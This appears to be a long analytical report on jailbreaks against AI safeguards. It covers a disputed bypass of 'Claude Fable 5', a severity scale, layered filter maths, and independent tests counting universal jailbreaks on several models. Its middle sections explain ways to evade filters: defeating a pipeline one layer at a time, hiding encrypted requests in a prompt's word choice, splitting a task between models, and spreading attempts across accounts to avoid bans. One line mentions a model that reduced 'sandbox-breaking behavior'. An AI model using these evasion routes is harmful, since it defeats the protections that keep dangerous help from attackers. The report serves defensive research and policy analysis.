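The administration publicly described the bypass as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". According to Anthropic, the directive gave no details of the national security concern, and by June 12 the company had received only verbal evidence. In CNAS's account, which is somewhat less favorable to Anthropic, the government acted after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline.

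Anthropic called the bypass narrow and later placed it in the minor category. It tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that recalling every developer's products over such findings would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

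These comparisons are good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the technique itself would give them little. A bypass that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws in one body of code might also get it to find hard ones in another, and a test limited to the reported examples would not show whether it could. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

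It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined both the safeguards in place at launch and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgment, if reported accurately, was about the safeguards as a whole and not the danger of this one bypass.

Most outside critics focused more on the harm the suspension could do than on the bypass. Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They argued that the ban could slow the people who find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised two presidents, told Stokel-Walker that the government had used export controls as its legal tool but really wanted to stop everyone,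 including Americans, from using the model. He also thought depriving allies of good defensive tools would harm American security.

CNAS called the severity contested and took no side on it. It objected mainly to the lack of a settled process for deciding such cases. The restrictions ended with some form of agreement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks in the models, notify the government of malicious activity and collaborate on future releases.

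### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic developed its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners in the software industry to try to settle such disputes through a common standard. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get the level:

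- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score of 4 if the model's output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
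- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

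Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in common logging software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. One that does so today is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

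Going by Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the bypass would score zero for capability gain and therefore be rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it was. Anyone who considers the bypass serious has to dispute the capability-gain score. The scale doesn't resolve that dispute, because assessors still have to decide whether to score the answers someone actually obtained or the ones the technique might obtain later.

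CNAS proposed its own four axes for rating jailbreaks in June. Three of them (universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how widely people can obtain the jailbreak) roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth is depth, or whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or throughout an agent's long task. This seems useful for cybersecurity, where an attack usually takes many steps. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, so that the rating wouldn't depend on the claims of the company that sells the model.

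### What blocked users say

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a false alarm must be lower. But an average over all users doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt people who work in security. If 3 percent of sessions involve security work, and the filters interrupt all of those sessions and no others, the average is only 3 percent.

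Early complaints suggest that something like this happened. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Fable 5 refused even harmless tasks, such as reading a blog post, if they related to cybersecurity. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that merely asking for secure code triggered the switch to the older model, and suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. Both comments appear in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the service had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic's published categories list incident response as benign.

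These are a few people's first impressions, and people who have had no trouble with a filter seldom write about it. Still, they all describe false alarms, and Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some benign requests at first.

Later complaints were more about safeguards that kept people from finishing defensive work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Anthropic's coding tool that November to look for security problems in their own product. It found one that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it before it made the change. The engineer turned to an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, which demonstrated the problem, helped fix it and checked the fix.

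The engineer also argues that the safeguards barely hinder criminals, who can use open models with the refusals removed. This is a strong objection to blocking tasks that open models can already do, and Anthropic largely concedes it in its own low-risk category. The objection is weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, which are the most important ones for the filters to catch.

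### Verified access for professionals

If the company cannot tell from the text of a request whether the sender is a defender, it can ask for proof. Suppose vetting reduced the share of attackers among people sending a certain request from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Blocking the request would then stop 99,999 defenders for each attacker, so the company could reasonably decide to answer it.

OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for access to less restricted models when Fable 5 came out, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first gave approved organizations reduced safeguards only on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the program would expand to Mythos-class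 models. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program now does the same for biologists.

The engineer who turned to GLM 5.3 had looked at the requirements and objected to nearly all of them. Applicants wait several business days, hand over an identity document, give up any exemption from Anthropic's data retention, and may still be turned down. A security company that needs the access every day may find that acceptable, but it is a poor fit for programmers who run into a block once a month, and they maintain much of the world's software.

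Enterprise customers who haven't joined the verification program can still use a Mythos model through Anthropic's product Claude Security, which limits what they can get out of the model. Claude Security runs the model in the background to scan a customer's code, and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never prompts the model directly, so can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic says the scans are for code the customer owns. This condition matters because a list of unrepaired flaws in someone else's software would help an attacker even without an exploit.

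### Changes up to Fable 5.2

Anthropic loosened the biology filter first. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. On August 7 it reported that this had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork mostly went through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on dangerous content, but did not report in the announcement how many attacks the old and new versions missed.

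Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reported 85 percent fewer for biology, but this figure probably reflects the August improvement, since Anthropic says Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

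The more important change was in what Anthropic meant to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits. Such searches were the main activity that Amazon's technique had unlocked, and Anthropic had retrained its filters to stop that technique two months earlier. The change only partly supports the company's view that the bypass was minor, because rival developers had also had the summer to improve their models, and by Anthropic's own standard, better rival models make the same help less dangerous.

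Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, yet the company reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the new classifier was better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The filters still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

Fable 5.2 arrived in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with blocks down about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, cybersecurity must have accounted for roughly three quarters of them under Fable 5.1. The filters still stop penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

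Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. The fall in blocks is not evidence for or against this claim. When attacks make up only a small percentage of what a filter blocks, total blocks can fall by half whether the filter misses no more attacks than before or ten times as many. Only testing with new attacks can show which has happened.

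## What several layers add together, and what they still miss

Most hosted services use several safeguards in a row, such as a filter on the prompt, the model's own refusals and a filter on the answer. Each one adds protection only to the extent that it stops attacks the others miss.

Suppose a prompt filter misses 10 percent of attacks, and an answer filter misses 5 percent in a separate test. The share that gets past both is

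P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If a prompt filter misses 10 percent of attacks, an answer filter tested separately misses 5 percent, and their errors are independent, then 0.5 percent of attacks get past both (0.10 × 0.05). But an attack that fools one filter is often hard for the other too. If the answer filter misses 60 percent of the attacks that the prompt filter missed, 6 percent get through, twelve times as many. The answer filter must then miss at least 6 percent of all attacks, so the separate test that gave 5 percent was too easy.

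Even a weak link between the errors matters. If the filters miss shares a and b of attacks, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = ab + ρ × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

With the same miss rates of 10 and 5 percent, the share of attacks that gets through both layers rises from 0.5 percent if their misses are independent to 1.15 percent if the misses have a correlation of only 0.1. Combining layers therefore helps more when they miss different attacks.

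Real filters can overlap almost completely. Chang and colleagues ran their full set of jailbreak prompts against ChatGLM3-6B and counted how many each defense caught from the prompt alone, and how many from either the prompt or the answer. The table shows their results as miss rates, in percent.

| Defense | Missed by the prompt check | Missed by both checks | Share of missed prompts that the answer check also missed |
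|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 60.5 | 60.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 86 |
| GuardrailAgent | 6.9 | 6.1 | 88 |

The last column makes answer filtering look somewhat worse than it is, because some of the missed prompts got harmless answers, which an answer filter should allow. The measurements are also noisy. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target, Llama Guard 4 caught 69.4 percent of attacks from the prompt alone but 69.1 percent from the prompt or the answer, which is impossible if both figures come from the same run. The overlap is still clearly large.

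### What makes failures differ

Two filters are more likely to fail on different attacks if they learned from different training data, because each has its own gaps. It also helps if they receive different inputs. A prompt filter and an answer filter built on the same model may share a blind spot for a whole subject, but the attacker still has to disguise both the prompt and the answer. Filters also tend to fail differently if one reads text and the other reads the model's activations, which is probably why Anthropic's probe and text classifier worked so well together.

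If a service lets either of two filters block a request alone, their false alarms add up. Two filters that each block 0.05 percent of harmless requests can together block up to 0.1 percent. Averaging the filters' scores avoids this.

Suppose two classifiers each give harmless requests an average score of 0 and attacks an average score of 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the two scores has a standard deviation of √[(1 + ρ)/2], where ρ is now the correlation between the scores. A lower correlation narrows the bell curves for harmless requests and attacks, so they overlap less. The table shows the share of attacks missed when the threshold blocks 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

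| Correlation between the scores | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no better than one classifier) | 4.4% |
| 0.9 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0.008% |

A second classifier that mostly agrees with the first adds barely enough to justify its computation, while one that agrees half as much cuts misses to less than a sixth without increasing false alarms. These figures apply only to a fixed population of attacks, because an attacker who looks for prompts that lower both classifiers' scores will change the correlation between them.

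### Attackers who work through the layers

Timm and colleagues recommend several failsafes and compare them to the engines of an aircraft, which can land safely after one fails. The comparison is only partly right, because engines usually fail by accident, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for a way past each safeguard. *STACK*, a 2025 FAR.AI study by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, found that an attacker can defeat a layered pipeline one layer at a time.

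The first lesson for designers is to hide which layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues' main test assumed that attackers could tell, and without that information they would find it much harder to know what to change. A service can give the same refusal whichever safeguard intervened. Timing is harder to hide, because a refusal halfway through an answer shows that it didn't come from the prompt filter. A refusal that explains nothing is also less useful to honest users. A reasonable compromise is to say that a safeguard intervened without saying which.

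The second lesson is to keep the layers independent, but developers disagree about whether the filter that checks answers should also see the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues kept the prompt away from their answer filter, because text that fools a prompt filter might also fool a second filter that reads it. Anthropic gave its classifier the whole exchange, because an answer can look harmless without its prompt. Both concerns are valid, and a service could use an answer-only filter alongside an exchange classifier, though this would take more computation. McKenzie and colleagues expect that real pipelines may need an exchange classifier for ambiguous cases.

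Timm and colleagues likewise advise developers to use independent input and output filters. They also recommend monitoring the model's written reasoning and internal signals, training the model to give trusted instructions more weight than the user's text, and testing combinations of jailbreak techniques.

Developers should therefore test the whole pipeline with attacks designed for pipelines. Older attacks made for unguarded models may all fail and leave the developer overconfident. McKenzie and colleagues similarly criticize Anthropic's red-teaming of its first classifiers. They accept that the red-teaming may represent attackers of low to medium skill, but argue that a time-limited exercise could lead developers to severely overestimate security.

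### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

McKenzie and colleagues made every filter smaller than the model it guarded, and they expect most real services to do the same to save time and money. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they guard. Under a cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no such prompt filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

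The assumption is that *time-lock puzzles* exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers. The best-known version picks two large secret primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where r is a random number and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to start from r and square t times, and each squaring needs the result of the one before. The creator has a shortcut. Because the powers of r repeat in a cycle whose length divides (p − 1)(q − 1), the creator can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by that number.

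For example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. The solver has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator only has to divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and compute 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications, while the solver needs billions.

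In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that is the solution to such a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random bits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker can replace those bits with the puzzle and encrypted request. The resulting prompt looks ordinary and is statistically indistinguishable from one written with real randomness. The model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

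Ball and colleagues prove further results for stronger filters. "Polynomial time" in the table is the usual theoretical standard for an efficient program, and it includes filters that run much more slowly than the model.

| What the filter checks | Filters covered | Assumption | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Find and solve hidden puzzles |
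| Prompts | Any that run in polynomial time | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Share a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Any that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption | Obey messages encrypted with its public key |
| Answers | Any that run in polynomial time | Time-lock puzzles | Hide harm in its answers |

The models in these proofs are artificial. No developer would knowingly build one that looks for encrypted instructions in the choice of words, and three of the four results require a model that works with the attacker or against its users. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often come before real ones, and that experiments have found models behaving deceptively. That is a fair reason to treat the theorem as a warning, but it shows only that such models exist, not how often a filter on an ordinary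 chatbot will fail.

### Whether the assumptions still stand

The best-known time-lock puzzle, like RSA encryption, depends on the difficulty of factoring a number n. A filter that could quickly find n's prime factors, p and q, could use the creator's shortcut. This became a serious possibility in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems.

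Outsiders have drawn different conclusions about RSA. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US National Security Agency suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to newer standards, which would be odd advice if RSA had been broken. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the weak point was probably common 256-bit elliptic curves, a different technique, and that RSA might be fine for now. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, the head of the internet company Cloudflare told people to "assume anything that uses RSA". On balance, RSA is probably still secure against ordinary computers, though a large enough quantum computer would break it.

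The theorem doesn't have to rely on RSA. Ball and colleagues point to newer time-lock puzzles based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers. Anthropic's AI found a quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but outside cryptographers judged it far from practical in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, which the reviewers took as meaningful evidence for the security of those lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that the work does not weaken systems built on unstructured lattices. Goldwasser co-authored the filtering theorem and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so the outside review is stronger evidence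 here.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many hardness results had assumed the hypothesis, but the filtering theorem does not. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves the logic problem 3-SAT in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n). This is slower growth than the hypothesis allowed but still much faster than any polynomial, so one-way functions can still exist.

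Even if every one of these assumptions were false, filters could still fail, because one version of the secret-key result needs no assumptions. If the model and the attacker share a random key as long as the harmful message, the attacker can hide one such message perfectly from any filter, however powerful.

### What the theorem leaves open

The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, since such a filter can solve the same puzzles. Ball and colleagues object that this filter would need as much compute as the model, and that the developer would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. A service could accept the extra compute for the small share of traffic that looks suspicious, as cascades do, but the theorem would still apply to the first stage, which would be a weak filter that uses less compute.

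The proof doesn't apply to activation probes either, because it concerns filters that have no access to the model's weights or internal workings. By the time the model answers the hidden request, it has solved the puzzle, and its activations may represent the request in decoded form. A probe could then detect the request without solving the puzzle itself, though it isn't guaranteed to.

Output filters are the least constrained layer. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to judge from the answer. Their impossibility result therefore concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Harm is much easier to judge in detailed instructions for making a weapon, at least when they are in plain language. The result may matter more for cybersecurity, where the same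 code can help an attacker or a defender.

### Harm assembled from harmless parts

An attacker can also avoid the filters without disguising anything, by asking questions that are harmless on their own in separate conversations and combining the answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls these *mosaic prompts*.

A filter that judges each conversation separately can't solve this by being more accurate. Suppose a project needs the answers to five questions, and 1 percent of a million chemistry students ask each of them. Blocking any one question would stop about 10,000 students to hinder one attacker. If students chose their questions independently, the chance that a given student asks all five would be one in ten billion. Real students take the same courses and ask related questions, so innocent overlaps would be much more common than this, but asking all five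 would still be stronger evidence of an attack than asking any one. The filter can't use that evidence because no single conversation contains all five questions.

An attacker may split a harmful task between models from different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but harmless parts of tasks to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that does not. The combination produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either model alone. In one version, the weak model worked out which harmless questions to ask the capable one.

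Dividing a task this way limits what any defense against jailbreaks can achieve, since the capable model never gives a forbidden answer. It is less clear how much it helps with the most serious projects. Someone has to know how to divide the work and recombine the results, and the non-experts whom Sharma and colleagues worry about mostly lack that knowledge. A weak model can supply some of it for a short script, but probably much less for a weapon, where some of the subtasks are themselves dangerous.

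### Monitoring across conversations

A filter that misses 95 percent of individual jailbreak attempts can still expose the person making them if the provider looks for patterns across an account's conversations, including blocked attempts. Suppose the filter flags 5 percent of an attacker's exchanges and 0.05 percent of an ordinary user's, and a person reviews every account with at least three flags in 200 exchanges. The attacker can expect ten flags and has a 99.7 percent chance of being reviewed, while an ordinary user's chance is about 1.5 in 10,000.

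The weakness of this rule is that false alarms fall repeatedly on the same people. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked 3.4 percent of real users' chemistry questions. A chemist who asked 200 such questions could expect about seven flags and a 97 percent chance of a review. Counting flags therefore isn't enough, and a person or an automated system has to read the account's requests. This is slow, and it requires the provider to keep conversations that many customers would rather it deleted.

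An attacker can also spread the attempts across accounts. With ten attempts on each of 20 accounts, the chance that at least one account reaches three flags falls to about 21 percent. The provider then has to link the accounts, for example through payment details. Mosaic prompts are even harder to catch, because the individual questions are harmless and raise no flags.

Most measured detection rates are for attacks within one conversation. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns, even when it processed the whole conversation. Detection across separate conversations and accounts is likely to be worse, because the monitor must first identify which of them belong together.

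### Retraining a filter from a few examples

No set of layers will stop every attack, so it matters how fast a provider can respond to one that gets through. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defense can learn from very few examples. The researchers had a language model write many variations on each observed jailbreak, then used these to update the defense. The best method fine-tuned an input classifier on them. After one example of each jailbreak strategy, it reduced the success rate more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for unfamiliar variants.

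An attack that worked 30 percent of the time would therefore work about 0.1 percent of the time in its original form and up to 2 percent of the time in a new variant. A patch clearly protects against more than the example that prompted it, but it becomes much weaker as attackers move away from that example. The variants still had something in common with the strategies in training, so the result gives little reason to expect protection against a completely new idea. It is also unclear whether the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 report, which blocks the reported technique over 99 percent of the time, would protect against one.

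GuardrailAgent gives similar evidence. Its full system, which also draws on descriptions of attack strategies from research papers, caught every prompt built on two well-known role-play templates. When the target was ChatGLM3-6B, it caught only about 76 percent of attacks by PAIR and 78 percent by TAP, a related method.

A system can only learn from mistakes it detects. GuardrailAgent relies on its answer filter to detect them, and in tests on ChatGLM3-6B that filter caught only about one in nine of the missed prompts, though some of the others did no harm. If two layers miss the same kind of attack, it gets through and the system cannot learn from it.

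Providers often take longer to notice a jailbreak than to patch it. Suppose a universal jailbreak circulates for ten days before the provider learns of it, and a patch takes another day. Learning of it five days sooner would shorten the exposure by 45 percent, while patching it in one hour would shorten the exposure by less than 9 percent.

### Bounties and bans

Bug bounties are one way to learn about jailbreaks sooner. They test a system and also buy examples for retraining before the finder shares or sells them. They can be cheap, as in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, where $55,000 in prizes drew about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly $15 an hour. The low average is also a weakness, since a specialist can earn far more elsewhere.

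The protection a company gains from buying and patching a jailbreak depends on how many others exist. If ten techniques work and the company patches four, a criminal who found one of the ten at random has a 60 percent chance of having one that still works. The real odds are probably better for the company, because bounty hunters and criminals both find the easiest techniques first. Duplicate reports give a rough idea of how many techniques remain undiscovered. If one team finds six techniques, another finds five, and three are the same, the standard estimate of the total is 6 × 5 / 3, or ten. This estimate would be too low if the teams search in similar ways.

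Account bans work mainly against the search for a jailbreak, because an automated search may send thousands of prompts that the filters flag. If a provider closes an account after three flags, a search that draws 10,000 flags will use up about 3,300 accounts, which would cost about $33,000 at $10 per account. Someone who receives a finished jailbreak may need only one account and never trigger a flag. Attackers can also do part of the search on open models, where nobody can ban them.

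Most flags are false alarms, so bans have to be slower than blocks. A review before each ban protects innocent customers but gives the attacker more time. A ban also covers only one company's service. Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards may try other models, and they found that the cost of breaking the leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

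## Bypass rates and costs in independent tests

An attack success rate depends on which requests the testers choose, how many tries they allow and how they grade the answers, so two papers can report 90 percent and 10 percent for the same attack and both be correct.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the grading method and the number of tries affect success rates. They ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open models with the same 50 harmful requests and graded the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. A fine-tuned classifier gives each answer a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers by how specific and convincing they are. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks, in percent, averaged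 over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under Qwen3-30B. The researchers read 50 of the answers it got from the model Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal but are useless to an attacker.

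Qwen3-30B looks like the most sensible of the three graders, but it wasn't neutral because it also generated the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under its grading. The researchers had not checked its judgments against independent labels.

Another ranking reversed when two attacks on Vicuna were given the same limit on answers per request. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64 percent of the time with up to 25 answers, while DeepInception succeeded 32 percent of the time with only one. When both could get up to five, DeepInception succeeded 66 percent of the time and the rewriting attack 16 percent. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

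Repeating a plain request can produce results that look like a successful jailbreak. Llama 2 answered none of the 50 plain requests on the first try. The researchers then sent each request 100 times, with randomness at an ordinary default setting. Half of the requests produced at least one answer that Qwen3-30B classified as harmful, though the researchers' informal reading put the share at about 42 percent. An attack that succeeds on 50 percent of requests in 100 tries may therefore work no better than repeating the plain request.

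Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers, if its errors are independent. Keyword matching counted a success for each of the 50 repeated requests, but some of the answers it accepted were incoherent.

The experiment was small, and the researchers did not repeat it to measure how much the rates vary by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 96.0 and 2.7 percent. Comparisons are most trustworthy when a single tester runs the same attacks on several models, with the same requests, number of attempts and graders.

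### How FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI made such a comparison of leading commercial models in the summer of 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These were 23 framings that carry the request, 21 additions such as personas or invented earlier turns, 17 transformations such as encodings, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer built another 500, favoring techniques that tend to work in practice but not tailoring them to any model.

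The test set had 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half openly stated a harmful aim, and the rest were technical questions that stated no intent but whose answers have little legitimate use. The researchers jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and used it to write most of the requests. Outside experts reviewed the technical questions and agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap most with industrial ones.

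Running every attack on every request for four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts. The researchers therefore screened the attacks in stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain. It stayed in for a given model and domain if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests from that domain, and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 54 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

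The first stage used 240,000 prompts. It should have discarded few real universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works on three quarters of requests has about a 97 percent chance of passing a test that requires at least four successes in eight requests.

Members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 answers by hand to check the automated graders. A second look at the disagreements showed that the graders had wrongly marked 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. A failed technique would need dozens of false positives among 72 requests to count as a universal jailbreak, which is implausible at a 2.3 percent error rate. The missed successes matter more because they can put an effective technique below the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

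The 23.6 percent figure probably understates the share of real jailbreaks that the graders missed. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that attacks often defeated, the researchers sampled roughly equal numbers of answers the graders had flagged and answers they had not. People judged 58 of the 206 unflagged answers, or 28 percent, to be real jailbreaks. Most attacks in the full test failed, so unflagged answers made up a much larger share of it, and the graders would have missed a larger share of the real jailbreaks. Based on this sample, a technique recorded as working on 68 percent of requests actually worked on about 75 percent.

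The counts for weak models are therefore probably too low. But grader error is unlikely to explain a count of zero on a strong model. In 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the reviewers found no real jailbreak that the graders had missed.

### What the search found

Timm and colleagues tested the newest models in the week of July 13. For the row on plain requests, they asked each model ten times without a jailbreak and counted it if any answer was harmful.

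| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |
| Plain requests answered, of 360 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the two weaker models, attacks were far more successful when an expert chose the techniques than when they were chosen at random. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since both kinds of attack did well in the same domains.

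Newer models were not always safer. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. On a leaderboard that the security vendor F5 (2026) published in August, Fable 5 ranked first and Grok 4.5 last, as they did in FAR.AI's tests.

The researchers also recorded how often each service blocked a plain request before the model began to answer. The next table averages these rates for the technical and the openly harmful requests, alongside the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It omits Fable 5 because its service blocked every plain request in every domain.

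| Domain | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

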